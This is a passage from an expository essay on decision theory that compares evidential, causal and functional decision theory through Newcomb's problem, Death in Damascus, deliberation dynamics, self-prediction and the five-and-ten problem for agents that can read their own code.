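If V is the value of the outcome and E is its average, the three theories choose the act a that maximises

evidential: E(V | act = a)

causal: E(V | do(act = a))

functional: E(V | do(output of the procedure = a)).

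The "do" operation comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. It sets one quantity to a chosen value and recalculates only the quantities that depend on it in a diagram. Causal and functional decision theory both use this operation, but they apply it to different quantities.

Yudkowsky and Soares explain the idea with two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both adding 6288 and 1048. Neither affects the other, but someone who imagines the sum being something other than 7336 should imagine both displays changing. Yudkowsky and Soares call this link "subjunctive dependence". In Newcomb's problem, the prediction depends on the player's procedure in this way, so taking one box is worth 990,000 and taking both is worth 11,000. The agent cooperates in the twin dilemma. She smokes in the lesion problem, because the lesion doesn't depend on what her procedure returns.

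A letter about termites separates functional from evidential decision theory more cleanly than the lesion does. A homeowner has heard a rumour that her house has termites, and the damage would cost her $1,000,000. An honest predictor finds out whether the rumour is true, then sends her a letter demanding $1,000. The predictor explains that she sent it only because either the house has no termites and the owner will pay, or it has termites and the owner won't pay. An evidential decision theorist pays, because paying would be proof that the house has no termites. But paying doesn't get rid of termites. If the chance of termites is 0.1, owners who would pay lose 0.1 × $1,000,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $100,900 on average, and owners who would refuse lose $100,000. Causal and functional decision theorists both refuse.

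*Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) presented functional decision theory in the *Journal of Philosophy*, but the theory remains controversial. Bentham's Bulldog objects in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026) that it is too vague to recommend anything and that the recommendations its supporters draw from it are implausible. Two philosophers had already made both objections in more detail.

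### When do two processes run the same procedure?

MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, compares an ordinary calculator with a foreign one that shows a minus sign exactly when the ordinary one doesn't. If the sign means "negative" in the foreign country too, the second calculator works out the sum and then reverses its sign, so the two run different procedures. If it means "positive" there, they run the same procedure and write the answer differently. MacAskill thinks no physical fact about the machines determines which description is correct. But functional decision theory needs such a fact, because its advice depends on whether the predictor's model runs the same procedure as the player.

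A predictor may also succeed without modelling any decision procedure. MacAskill imagines that Scots tend to take one box, the English tend to take two, and the predictor looks only at nationality. Functional decision theory would apparently treat this as a mere correlation, like the one in the lesion case, and recommend taking both boxes. But the argument for taking one box does not seem to depend on how the predictor makes her predictions.

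Abram Demski, a co-author of *Embedded Agency*, replied to MacAskill in the comments on the essay. He accepts that nobody has a satisfactory account of which things depend on a procedure, but points out that causal decision theory also starts from a causal diagram that someone else has to supply. He also argues that we need facts about which computation a system is running anyway, for example to say whether an organism is suffering. He concedes that a predictor who uses a method as crude as nationality may give the player no reason to take one box. Or the player's choice may be partly linked to the prediction, if whatever makes this player take two boxes also influences some other Scots.

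The comparison with causes is only partly reassuring, because researchers can often discover causes by experiment, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares say that working out the structure of subjunctive dependence from experiment is perhaps the theory's largest open problem. Partial links would help with another of MacAskill's objections. He imagines turning a lesion into a predictor by tiny steps and objects that the theory's advice must change at some arbitrary point. His objection stands if a process either runs the procedure or doesn't, because the calculated value then jumps. If dependence comes in degrees, the value of taking one box rises gradually and at some point overtakes the value of taking both, as happens in any theory that compares expected utilities.

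The theory's third step has a further problem. A function that returns "one box" for a certain input does so necessarily, just as 6288 + 1048 is necessarily 7336, so the player has to imagine that a mathematical truth is false to consider taking both boxes. Schwarz (2018), in *On Functional Decision Theory*, objects that any conclusion follows from a mathematical falsehood, so if the function had returned "two boxes", box B would have been both empty and full.

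Yudkowsky and Soares reply that mathematicians reason comfortably about whether an unproved conjecture is false, even though its falsity may turn out to be a contradiction. This seems right as long as the player doesn't yet know what her procedure will return, but it helps less when an agent can read its own source code and prove what it will do. Schwarz suggests avoiding the problem by imagining something false but possible, such as "I am the kind of agent who takes both boxes here". Such an agent could easily exist, so imagining one doesn't require changing any arithmetic.

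### Advice that loses in the situation one is in

Suppose now that box B is transparent as well, and the predictor fills it only if she expects the player to leave box A behind on seeing both boxes full. Under causal and evidential decision theory, a player who sees the million also takes the $1,000 in box A, since both amounts are in plain view. Under functional decision theory, the player leaves the $1,000 behind. A player whose procedure does this can expect $990,010, compared with $11,000 for one whose procedure takes both, because 99% of the time the player finds the million, and otherwise finds box B empty and takes the $1,000.

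Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A driver who is very good at detecting lies finds a traveller dying in the desert, and will rescue them only if she believes their promise to pay her $1,000 in town. Once in town, the traveller gains nothing by paying, but travellers who would not pay mostly die in the desert. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the two cases have the same structure, so people who would pay the driver should also leave the $1,000 in the box.

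MacAskill answers with a harsher example. Someone must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb, which will burn them to death if they take that box. The right box is empty and costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor ran a simulation of this person and put the bomb in the left box only if the simulation chose the right one. The predictor makes one mistake in a trillion trillion predictions, and she left a note saying she expected them to choose the right box. They are the last person in the universe, so nobody will learn from or respond to what they do.

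According to MacAskill, an agent who follows functional decision theory should take the left box and burn. If the agent's procedure returned "left", the simulation would almost certainly have chosen left too, so there would have been no bomb and the agent would have saved $100. He thinks this breaks the basic rule that someone who knows for certain what each option leads to should choose the one with the best outcome.

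Demski replies that we should judge the advice by the odds stated in the story. Always choosing left means burning to death once in a trillion trillion times, while always choosing right costs $100 almost every time. Left is therefore the better rule unless burning to death is more than 10²⁶ times as bad as losing a dollar. He compares the person facing the bomb to a gambler who took a bet at excellent odds, lost, and then called the bet irrational.

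But the gambler can't take back the bet, whereas the person facing the bomb can still choose the other box. Demski's reply shows that it was good to be disposed to take the left box, but not that someone who now sees the bomb has a reason to act on that disposition.

Another commenter on the essay notes that the example also doesn't specify what the simulation saw. If it saw an empty left box, the best rule is to take the left box when it is empty and the right box when the left holds a bomb, and the conflict disappears. If it saw a bomb, the person facing the bomb can't tell whether they are the simulation. If they are, taking the left box would save the real person $100. This matters to people who care equally about both versions of themselves, but not to those who care only about whoever is looking at the bomb. So the objection is strongest against people who are selfish in this narrow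 sense, which most people probably are.

Schwarz makes the same kind of objection with an ordinary threat. Someone being blackmailed can avoid ruin by paying $1 once, and will never be blackmailed again. Functional decision theory tells them to refuse, because someone who refuses would probably not have been blackmailed. Schwarz objects that "not being blackmailed isn't on the table," since the person is already facing the threat.

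However, whether an agent following functional decision theory refuses blackmail depends on how often the blackmailer mistakenly threatens people who would refuse. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a blackmailer who demands $1,000 to stop a leak that would cost the victim $1,000,000, and who makes the threat only if she expects the victim to pay. If she wrongly threatens 0.09% of those who would refuse, refusing costs $900 on average and paying costs $1,000, so the agent refuses. If she wrongly threatens more than 0.1% of them, the agent pays.

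### Judging acts and judging agents

People who take one box end up much richer on average than people who take both, and they cite this as an argument for their choice. Lewis, in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), replies for the causal theorists that those who took both boxes never had a million to take, because the riches were "reserved for the irrational". The philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper had reached the same conclusion. If a good predictor rewards people for being predictably irrational, irrational people will get rich, but that is no argument against being rational.

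Lewis admits that this doesn't settle the argument. He asks whether a predictor could do the same to evidential decision theorists by promising a million for whichever choice is irrational by their theory. But the promise would make that choice excellent news, and therefore rational by their standard. A predictor could do this only by surprising them. One-boxers can therefore consistently deny that rational people could knowingly end up poor in this way, and Lewis calls the result a standoff.

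The two sides are partly answering different questions: which act is best for a player who already faces the boxes, and which kind of agent it is best to be or to build. A causal decision theorist can take both boxes and still agree with one-boxers on the second question. If she were designing a robot before the predictor examined it, she would make it take one box, because her design would affect the prediction.

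Yudkowsky and Soares object that causal decision theory recommends replacing itself. Some causal theorists, including Joyce, accept this and hold that what is rational can change over time. MacAskill proposes to judge acts, characters and rules separately, each by its effects, so defecting can be the right act even if a cooperator is the right sort of person to be. He compares this with chess, where checkmate decides who has won but players do better by following rules of thumb, such as not bringing the queen out early. He also doubts that functional decision theory is the best procedure to follow, because nobody could run its calculations all day and because it would be a terrible theory to hold in a world that burned its followers at the stake.

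Yudkowsky and Soares reply that no theory is safe from an environment that punishes people for holding it. They claim only that theirs does at least as well as its rivals in "fair" problems, where the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves in that problem. They admit that they can't yet define fairness precisely. Schwarz adds that causal theorists won't accept Newcomb's problem as fair, since the outcome also depends on a box's contents, which the player can't change. *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* (2026) defends the idea of fair problems and argues that critics would never hold any other way of making decisions to so strict a standard. But if a definition of fairness already assumes what the player controls, it can't be used to settle that question.

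Designers may learn from experiments which agents prosper. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (Topper, 2020) simulates a population in which agents that follow functional decision theory compete with agents that follow the other theories. Such results depend on which problems the simulated agents face, and they bear on which agents to build rather than on what a player facing the boxes should do.

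A designer has other ways to get cooperation. Schwarz would build a causal decision theorist who cares about other people. Suppose the agent in the twin dilemma values her twin's money as much as her own. If the twin cooperates, cooperating is worth 2,000,000 and defecting 1,001,000. If the twin defects, cooperating is worth 1,001,000 and defecting 2,000. Cooperating is better either way, without any change to the boundary or the decision theory. This wouldn't help with Newcomb's predictor, who has no money at stake, but Schwarz thinks such predictors practically never turn up.

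Chris Leong, who writes about decision theory online, makes a related distinction between embedded and external decision problems. In an embedded problem, the agent is inside the situation and knows how she decides, so her decision theory both evaluates her options and gives her information about the world, including what she and her copies will do. If she knows that she always takes one box, it is hard to say what she would have won by taking two. In an external problem, someone outside the situation compares different agents, who don't have to follow the theory used to judge them. Some take one box and some take two, so the evaluator can ask how each does without contradiction.

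This contrast also resolves a puzzle about the smoking lesion. If everyone in that world followed evidential decision theory, nobody would smoke, and smoking could not be evidence of a lesion. The problem therefore makes sense only if some people decide differently. An outsider can use evidential reasoning to evaluate those people, but an evidential decision theorist who knows that everyone else reasons as she does can't consistently believe the story. The designer reasons from outside the problem. The player can try to do the same, but she then has to act on her conclusion, which is one of the things the predictor predicted.

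### Choosing the policy

Savage's version of decision theory suggests a way to restore the clean division between agent and environment. The agent can choose a whole policy before the prediction, instead of choosing an act. The columns of the decision table can then represent whether the predictor is right about the agent.

| | The predictor is right (probability 0.99) | The predictor is wrong (probability 0.01) |
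|---|---|---|
| Policy of taking only box B | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Policy of taking both boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

The policies are worth 990,000 and 11,000. The columns are now independent of the choice, as the weather is, because choosing a policy neither causes the predictor to make a mistake nor is evidence that she will. Causal, evidential and functional decision theory all choose the first row. This supports a suggestion from a correspondent in *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017), published by Yudkowsky and Soares's research group, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The correspondent thinks there may be nothing wrong with people's decision theories, and that people misdescribe problems with good predictors.

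A policy can take into account what the agent learns later. MacAskill worries that judging choices by earlier probabilities would make someone order an avocado sandwich after discovering that they prefer hummus. Demski answers that the best policy is to order whichever sandwich turns out to taste better. Choosing a policy gives a different result from choosing each act separately only when what the agent would do in one situation affects which situation she ends up in, as with the transparent boxes. In game theorists' terms, Demski says, functional decision theory requires a strategy to be best for the whole game, while causal decision theory also requires it to be best from each later point onwards.

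The new table helps only if the agent chooses before the prediction. A causal theorist who already faces the boxes will reject it, because the player's choice now determines whether the prediction is correct. Redrawing the boundary this way treats the earlier and later player as a single agent. Hedden did the opposite with the professor who would never write the article, treating the professor's later self as part of the environment. Schmied (2026), in *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, suggests that the disputed advice is about something like cooperating with one's past self. That may persuade someone who made a commitment, but most people who meet a predictor will never have chosen a policy.

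In the twin dilemma, choosing a policy in advance leads a causal decision theorist to cooperate only if the choice affects both twins. An engineer who installs the same policy in two robots does better to choose cooperation, because the choice affects both. But if two agents on opposite sides of the universe reason alike by coincidence, neither one's choice of policy affects the other's, however early it is made. A causal decision theorist in that position will choose a policy of defecting, for the same reason she would defect without a policy. Getting her to cooperate requires treating the shared procedure as the agent, which brings back the question of when two processes run the same procedure.

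Where a policy does restore the division between agent and environment, the process that produced the policy matters little. Newcomb's predictor rewards anyone who predictably takes one box, whatever their reasons. A lookup table with the entry "take only box B" would win as much as a philosopher who reached the same answer after years of thought. The two would be treated differently only in an environment that rewards a way of thinking for its own sake, such as one with a mind reader who pays people for believing in evidential decision theory.

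The interaction view can therefore handle Newcomb's problem if it counts what an agent would do as well as what it does. A record of the agent's behaviour may not show what it would do. For example, someone well known to be unwilling to pay blackmailers may never receive a blackmail letter, and so may never have to refuse.

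## Death in Damascus: when deliberating changes the evidence

In Newcomb's problem, causal decision theory recommends taking both boxes whatever the player expects to do. In other problems, its advice changes as soon as the agent starts to follow it. *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (Gibbard and Harper, 1978) illustrates this with an old story. A man meets Death in Damascus. Death looks surprised, then says that he is coming for the man tomorrow. The man flees to Aleppo that night. The next day Death finds him there and explains that he was surprised to see the man in Damascus because he knew they would meet in Aleppo.

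Gibbard and Harper then suppose that Death works from an appointment book, written weeks in advance from highly reliable predictions of where people will be. If the book names the city the man is in, he dies, and otherwise he lives. The man knows all this, so expecting to go to Aleppo gives him a reason to stay in Damascus, and expecting to stay gives him a reason to go.

Suppose that survival is worth 10, the trip to Aleppo costs 1, and the predictions are perfect.

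| | The book says Aleppo | The book says Damascus |
|---|---|---|
| Go to Aleppo | −1 | 9 |
| Stay in Damascus | 10 | 0 |

An evidential decision theorist expects to die in either city and stays in Damascus to avoid the journey, since 0 is better than −1. A causal decision theorist weights the columns by how likely each entry in the book is. Because the predictions are perfect, the probability that the book says Aleppo equals p, the man's current probability of going there. The options are therefore worth

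Aleppo: 10(1 − p) − 1

Damascus: 10p.

If the man thinks there is a 0.2 chance he will go to Aleppo, Aleppo is worth 7 and Damascus 2, so he should go. But once he is sure he will go, Aleppo is worth −1 and Damascus 10. If he changes his mind and becomes sure he will stay, Aleppo is worth 9 and Damascus 0.

The agent could calculate once and act on the answer. The online encyclopedia entry *Death in Damascus* describes someone who thinks there is only a 0.01% chance of suddenly travelling to Aleppo, concludes that Damascus is almost certainly the fatal city, and flees. The method is quick, but it uses a probability that is out of date as soon as the person decides to leave.

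### Changing one's mind in small steps

The philosopher Brian Skyrms modelled deliberation as repeated updating, most fully in his 1990 book *The Dynamics of Rational Deliberation*. The man calculates what each option is worth and shifts his probabilities a little towards the better one. This changes his beliefs about what Death's appointment book says, so he calculates again. Skyrms requires the shifts to "seek the good": the man raises the probability of an act only if it looks better than the status quo. The status quo is the average value of his options, weighted by how likely he currently is to take each one.

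One simple rule of this kind is to add 0.08 × (value of Aleppo − value of Damascus) to p in each round. Starting from 0.2, the man's deliberation goes like this:

| Round | Probability of going to Aleppo | Value of Aleppo | Value of Damascus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 7.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| 3 | 0.36 | 5.4 | 3.6 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| 5 | 0.42 | 4.8 | 4.2 |

The swings shrink until p settles at 0.45, the equilibrium of the man's deliberation. Both options are then worth 4.5, so he has no reason to shift further. The equilibrium is below one half because the journey reduces the value of going to Aleppo by 1, so Aleppo has to be slightly safer than Damascus to be equally attractive.

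Whether deliberation settles can depend on the size of its steps. With a multiplier of 0.02, p rises to 0.45 without overshooting, but with 0.1, it jumps between 0.2 and 0.7 forever. Armendt (2019) notes in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability* that deliberation which seeks the good is certain to settle in this problem if it changes continuously. If it moves in separate steps, it may swing back and forth, but it will still settle under plausible conditions, such as shifts that get smaller over time.

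### Stopping at 0.45

The man has to ride to Aleppo or stay in Damascus, even if his deliberation settles on a 45% probability of going to Aleppo. Philosophers who accept Skyrms's model disagree about what he should do at that equilibrium.

Arntzenius (2008), in *No Regrets*, approaches the question through a different example, borrowed from the philosopher Andy Egan. Johnny has a button that kills all psychopaths. Pressing it is worth 10 to him if he is not a psychopath and −100 if he is, and not pressing it is worth 0. He thinks there is only a 0.01 chance that he is a psychopath, so pressing is worth 8.9. But he also thinks that if he presses, there is a 0.9 chance that he is one. Once he has decided to press, pressing is worth −89, and he regrets the decision before acting on it. His deliberation settles when his probability of pressing is about 0.10 and his probability of being a psychopath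 is 1/11, which makes both options worth 0. (Arntzenius prints slightly different figures, but these are the ones that balance.)

Arntzenius says that a rational person ends deliberation in equilibrium. He calls this state a "mixed decision", by which he means only having certain probabilities for one's acts. This differs from deciding to let a random device choose, since people rarely have such a device in their heads, and having one would give them a different set of options. His theory therefore evaluates the probabilities rather than the acts, which he admits is "odd, to say the least". A person in equilibrium does not regret being there, but if the man then rides to Aleppo, he will believe on the way that he should have stayed, and the theory does not address this.

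Joyce reaches the equilibrium by another route, which Armendt describes. Joyce holds that people should use any freely available, relevant information before they choose. In each round of deliberation, the man learns which way he is leaning, and he stops gaining new information only at equilibrium. The options are then tied, so he may pick either one. Joyce accepts that the man will have grounds for regret afterwards.

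Armendt thinks causal decision theory needs neither addition. It evaluates the options by the agent's current beliefs, so if the agent gets tired or runs out of time, the rational act is the one that looks best at that moment. In the table above, a man interrupted in round 2 should stay and one interrupted in round 3 should go. Since the exact equilibrium is hard to find in most real problems, Armendt recommends that people who realize they are in this kind of situation "just pick".

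Egan uses cases like Johnny's to argue that causal decision theory is wrong because it recommends acts that the agent confidently expects to turn out worse than the alternative. Armendt replies that Egan takes advice suited to Johnny's first beliefs and applies it after those beliefs have changed. Schwarz writes in a blog post that he knows of nobody who has defended a causal theory that uses only the beliefs people have before deliberating. *Intentions and instability* also defends causal decision theory, arguing that Egan's objection fails if an agent's options are intentions. This moves the boundary between agent and environment inward, much as Hedden did when he argued that people's options are decisions.

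These replies answer the objection that causal decision theory ignores evidence, but the tie at the end is still troubling. Both options are worth 0 to Johnny at equilibrium, but deciding to press leaves him much worse off by the beliefs he will hold a moment later. He will then expect to lose 89, whereas if he decides not to press, he will at most regret missing a gain of 10.

The man in Damascus has a similar problem with his expected utility of 4.5. Plommer (2015), in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, argues that Arntzenius's approach often depends on calculating expected utilities incorrectly. In this case, at least, the man will not average 4.5, because Death's predictions are perfect and he dies wherever he goes. A group of such men, 45% of whom ride to Aleppo, would average −0.45, while a group who always stay would average 0. Suppose a merchant also offers the man a ticket for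 1 that pays 4 if he survives. At equilibrium he thinks the book names Aleppo with probability 0.45, so the ticket is worth a net 0.45 × 4 − 1 = 0.8 to him if he stays, and he should buy it even though he knows it will never pay.

A causal theorist can answer, as in Newcomb's problem, that the man's choice doesn't affect what is in the book. If the book lists Aleppo, he would live by staying in Damascus. This answer is consistent, but then 4.5 measures how good the options look when the man treats the book's contents as fixed, and shouldn't be read as a forecast.

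### Starting from somewhere else

In the Damascus problem, the man can start from any value of p and end at 0.45, as long as his steps aren't too large. Other problems have several equilibria. Suppose that instead of Death, a friend correctly predicts which city the man will visit and waits there, and that meeting him is worth 10. Aleppo is then worth 10p − 1 and Damascus 10(1 − p). A man who starts at p = 0.7 values Aleppo at 6 and Damascus at 3, so he leans further towards Aleppo until he is sure to go, which is worth 9. A man who starts at p = 0.3 ends up sure to stay in Damascus, which is worth 10. They end up in different cities only because they started with different expectations about what they would do.

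Arntzenius finds this dependence on the starting point "a bit unfortunate" for an ideally rational person, so he adds that such a person is always in the equilibrium with the highest utility, which here means staying in Damascus. He treats the step-by-step process as a "crutch" for seeing that an equilibrium exists, because an ideally rational person would never have had the wrong probabilities. The starting point then no longer matters, but only because the ideally rational person doesn't deliberate. A real person who begins at 0.7 and updates step by step will still end up in Aleppo.

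Arntzenius argues that an equilibrium always exists if there are finitely many acts and states and the updating rule is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the old probabilities never makes the new ones jump. With only two options, this is because a continuous rule that turns each value of p from 0 to 1 into a value in that range must leave at least one value unchanged. Requiring continuity excludes some strange predictors, such as one who pays people only if they finish deliberating without being certain what they will do. Schwarz notes that the guarantee also depends on modelling indecision in Skyrms's way, and that on other models some problems have no equilibrium.

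### What the table has to include

The walker in the umbrella example thinks the chance of rain is 0.6 before, during and after deciding, so a theory can ignore the process of deciding. In Damascus, the probabilities of the columns depend on p, which describes the agent while he is still deciding. Two men with the same preferences and the same knowledge of the book, one at p = 0.2 and the other at p = 0.7, should do opposite things if they have to act immediately. A table that contains only options, outcomes and the predictor's reliability doesn't determine what either should do.

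A defender of the interaction view could try what worked for the chess program and count p as part of the environment. The state would then include the man's current inclination, and his options would be to leave, stay or think for another round. But a chess search does not change the position it evaluates, whereas p is meant to describe what the man is about to do. His choice seems to be something that happens to him if he can only observe p, and if p is up to him, we may wonder why he needs a probability for it.

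### Acts with probabilities

The philosophers Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi argue that people cannot rationally assign probabilities to their own options while deciding what to do. Levi's slogan is that deliberation crowds out prediction. On this view, an agent's model of the world covers the weather, other people and even the agent's own choices next week, but leaves out the choice the agent is making now.

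The philosopher Richard Jeffrey's version of decision theory has no such gap. In Savage's scheme, only states have probabilities. Jeffrey treats acts, states and outcomes alike as propositions, which are statements that may be true or false, and an agent can assign a probability to any of them. "I go to Aleppo" is then the same kind of thing as "it rains". The value of an act A is

V(A) = P(S₁ | A) × u(A and S₁) + P(S₂ | A) × u(A and S₂) + …

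where P(S | A) is the probability of the state S given the act, usually defined as P(S and A)/P(A).

A betting example from Arntzenius shows what Jeffrey gains. Harry thinks the Yankees have a 0.9 chance of beating the Red Sox, and he must take one of two bets. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. If the states are which team wins, the Yankees bet has an expected value of 0.9 × $1 − 0.1 × $2 = $0.70, and the Red Sox bet has an expected value of −$0.70. But suppose Harry takes the states to be "I win my bet" and "I lose my bet". The Red Sox bet has the better payoff in each state, so it comes out ahead whatever probabilities he gives them. Every combination of bet and state is possible, so this division passes the test for a misplaced boundary that exposed the driver's mistake, yet it leads Harry to choose a bet he has a 0.9 chance of losing.

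Jeffrey's formula gives 0.7 and −0.7 for both tables, because Harry's chance of winning depends on which bet he takes. Jeffrey's theory therefore doesn't require the modeller to decide in advance which facts belong to the environment, but a causal theorist must decide this and use only states the agent can't affect.

Jeffrey's theory seems to need probabilities for acts, because P(A) is the denominator of its conditional probabilities, which are therefore undefined when P(A) is zero. Hájek defends probabilities for acts in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, but he prefers to treat conditional probabilities as basic, which removes this need for P(A). The evidential values in Damascus, −1 and 0, are also the same whether p is 0.2 or 0.7. So Jeffrey's theory allows agents to predict their own acts but gives them little reason to do so when evaluating their options.

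Causal decision theory gives a stronger reason to let agents assign probabilities to their own acts. Hájek points out that when an agent's acts are correlated with the state of the world, the agent can't have a probability for one without the other. A man with no probability of going to Aleppo has no probability that the book lists Aleppo, so he can't calculate what either option would cause. In Hájek's everyday example, he is choosing between a holiday in Italy and one in Iraq, and his wife will worry only if he goes to Iraq. If he can't assign a probability to going to Iraq, as Levi holds, he also can't estimate how likely she is to worry.

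### Betting on what one will do

Spohn and Levi's best-known argument starts from the idea that a person's degree of belief is the price at which they would bet. To someone who thinks rain has a probability of 0.7, a ticket that pays $1 if it rains is worth 70 cents. Spohn and Levi argue that this measure fails for beliefs about the person's own acts.

Suppose a diner values a glass of red wine at $5 and a glass of white at $4, and someone offers a ticket that pays $10 if the diner orders white. Ordering white with the ticket is worth $14 minus the ticket's price, and ordering red without it is worth $5, so the diner should pay up to $9 for the ticket. That would suggest a 90% probability of ordering white, although the diner would have ordered red without the ticket. A $20 ticket would be worth up to $19, suggesting 95%, while a 50-cent ticket would be worth nothing because it pays too little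 to change the order. The price depends on what the diner stands to gain, so it doesn't measure how likely the diner thought they were to order white.

Liu and Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, reach the same result in the philosopher Frank Ramsey's system, which defines degrees of belief by the gambles people would accept. A bet on whether someone accepts a gamble just adds a reward to one of their choices, so no combination of such bets can reveal a probability for the choice itself.

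The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz replied that when the offer of a bet influences the event, we should conclude that probabilities aren't so closely tied to betting. Hájek illustrates this with sleep. He is almost certain that he will fall asleep tonight, but if he stood to win a million dollars for falling asleep, he would probably still be awake at five in the morning, trying. He really was confident before anyone offered the bet, even though the bet would have destroyed that confidence. Hájek also objects that Spohn's argument has no premise about deliberation. A bet on next Tuesday's dinner would influence that dinner too, yet Spohn and Levi's side accepts that people can predict next Tuesday's choices.

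These replies succeed unless one defines a degree of belief as a betting price, as Ramsey's system does. Rabinowicz also distinguishes a weak thesis, that people who are choosing don't assign their options a probability of 0 or 1, from a strong one, that they assign them no probability at all. A man who settles at 0.45 violates only the strong thesis. Levi's *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (2007) defends the strong thesis and rejects Rabinowicz's version of the weak one.

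### Does the deliberator need the number?

Spohn also has an argument that doesn't depend on betting. He argues that people should choose the act with the best expected results, however likely they are to choose it, so a model of their decision doesn't need that likelihood. This is right about the umbrella and the wine, and nearly right about Jeffrey's theory. It is wrong about the model Skyrms developed after Spohn wrote in 1977, in which the whole process depends on the agent's probabilities for its own acts.

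Joyce seems to agree with Spohn on one point. Liu and Price quote Joyce as saying that it is always fallacious to reason, "I am likely (unlikely) to A, so I should A." The man in Damascus does reason from how likely he is to go, but he also infers from this what is probably in the book, and that gives him a reason to stay. Spohn's argument doesn't account for cases where a fact about the agent is also evidence about the world.

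Levi also argues that self-prediction would make the rules of rational choice pointless. If people are certain that they will choose rationally, they must regard only the rational options as possible, which leaves the rules with nothing to rule out. Hájek replies that rational people can doubt their own rationality. Even someone certain of choosing rationally may still need to work out which option is rational, and someone who is sure they won't order white wine is still able to order it. The last two points seem enough to defeat the argument, because they hold even for someone with no self-doubt.

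Hájek's own objection is that Levi's view makes probabilities behave strangely. A diner who thinks in the afternoon that there is a 50% chance of ordering red would lose that probability on opening the menu and acquire a new one after deciding, all without any outside evidence. Liu and Price answer this in *Heart of DARCness* (2019) with the example of a detective. Until lunch, Miss Marple is 75% sure that the butler did it. Then she finds new evidence and walks round the garden thinking about it. During the walk, it would be misleading to say that she is still 75% sure, but she has not yet reached a new figure. Real people take time to update their beliefs, so such gaps are common and harmless.

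This removes the objection but doesn't show that every deliberation involves a gap. Whether there is a gap depends on how the deliberator works. Liu and Price imagine two machines that choose at random. One tosses a coin inside itself and can estimate the result while the coin is in the air. The other has to unplug its own processor and toss that, so it can't estimate anything until it has finished. From outside, both might move left half the time and right half the time.

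### Two ways of asking what someone will do

The strongest case for Levi's view rests on a difference between first-person and third-person questions. Liu and Price describe a guest house whose owner asks a guest at breakfast, "Will you have toast?" The guest answers by deciding. If the owner asks whether the guest expects to order toast tomorrow, the guest can answer from experience. But if she asks both whether the guest will have toast today and whether the guest expects to order it today, the second question seems to repeat the first.

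Liu and Price explain this with the philosopher Richard Moran's idea of transparency. To find out whether someone else believes that it is raining, we look at evidence about that person. To say whether we believe it ourselves, we normally consider whether it is raining. Similarly, to know what we are about to do, we normally consider what there is reason to do. Liu and Price conclude that deliberating crowds out one way of knowing about oneself, which is using evidence as an observer would.

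Liu and Price also conclude that much of the dispute is about words. Joyce treats a partly formed intention as a kind of belief about what one will do, so he allows deliberating agents to have probabilities for their acts. Levi doesn't count intentions as beliefs. But Joyce holds that, while deciding, people may ignore evidence about what they are likely to do, which is close to what Liu and Price think Levi got right.

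Hájek disputes the contrast between the two perspectives. People usually have more evidence about their own choices than observers do, since they can notice a slight inclination towards the red wine before anyone else can. He also imagines someone who knows a lot about a person's decision, predicts it, and then discovers that they are that person. It would be odd if they could no longer make the prediction. Liu and Price can answer that the discovery changes the question from what that person will do to what to do. But the evidence is still as good as it was, so someone may have good reason to set a prediction aside and still be able to make it.

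There is also a moral worry, described in *Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning* (2020), that people who predict their own choices treat those choices as mere features of a situation they have to deal with. Hedden's professor, who turns down the article because of such a prediction, may seem to be evading responsibility in this way. But this is an objection to relying on some of these predictions and doesn't show that people can't make them.

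The man in Damascus uses both kinds of self-knowledge. The later values of p come from his deliberation, and Liu and Price allow probabilities of that kind. His starting value of 0.2 may instead come from evidence, such as how rarely he has travelled. The starting value hardly matters in the original problem, because he ends at 0.45 anyway. But when a friend is waiting, it determines where he goes, so anyone who forbids him to use such evidence must explain how else he should choose it.

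The two perspectives differ in substance, because an observer's perfect prediction may become false if it is shared with the person it is about. Death can consult his book without changing where the man goes, but if he showed the man an entry that said "Aleppo", the man would stay in Damascus and the book would be wrong.

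## The five-and-ten problem: an agent that can prove what it will do

The man in Damascus can only estimate where he will go, but a computer program with access to its own code may be able to prove what it will do. This ability can lead to a bad choice even when there is no predictor and nothing about the world is uncertain. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate this with the five-and-ten problem. An agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill. It wants as much money as possible, and it knows both its own program and how the world works.

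A dualistic agent choosing between a $5 bill and a $10 bill compares the two amounts and takes the $10. An embedded agent has to treat its own program as one more fact about the world. If the facts imply that it will take the $10, then to compare the bills it has to work out what would follow if it took the $5, even though it knows it won't.

The wiki entry *5-and-10* gives an informal example of how this can go wrong. The agent supposes that it takes the $5. It knows that it always takes the larger amount, so it infers that $5 is more than $10 and takes the $5.

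### Dividing by zero

Jeffrey's formula for the value of an act normally divides by the probability of the act. If the agent is certain that it will take the $10, its probability of taking the $5 is zero, and so is its probability of taking the $5 and getting any particular outcome. The formula therefore gives 0/0 for taking the $5. Hájek's proposal to treat conditional probabilities as basic would allow the agent to assign a value to taking the $5, but it doesn't determine what that value is.

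The agent can't easily avoid this certainty. Standard probability theory assigns probability 1 to whatever follows logically from what the agent knows. Savage's ideal person can't be uncertain about a digit of π, or about the output of a program whose code they know. Real agents can't work out everything that follows from what they know, but Demski and Garrabrant point out that they may still work out what they themselves will do.

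The gap is harmless if the agent is certain it will take the $10. But if the agent is certain it will take the $5, the value of taking the $10 is undefined, so the formula gives it no reason to switch.

### A program that searches for proofs

Demski and Garrabrant describe another agent that uses proofs instead of probabilities. Its world is a short program that pays $5 if the agent takes the $5 and $10 if the agent takes the $10. The agent can refer to the code of both programs, including its own, through a standard programming trick called quining. It works as follows:

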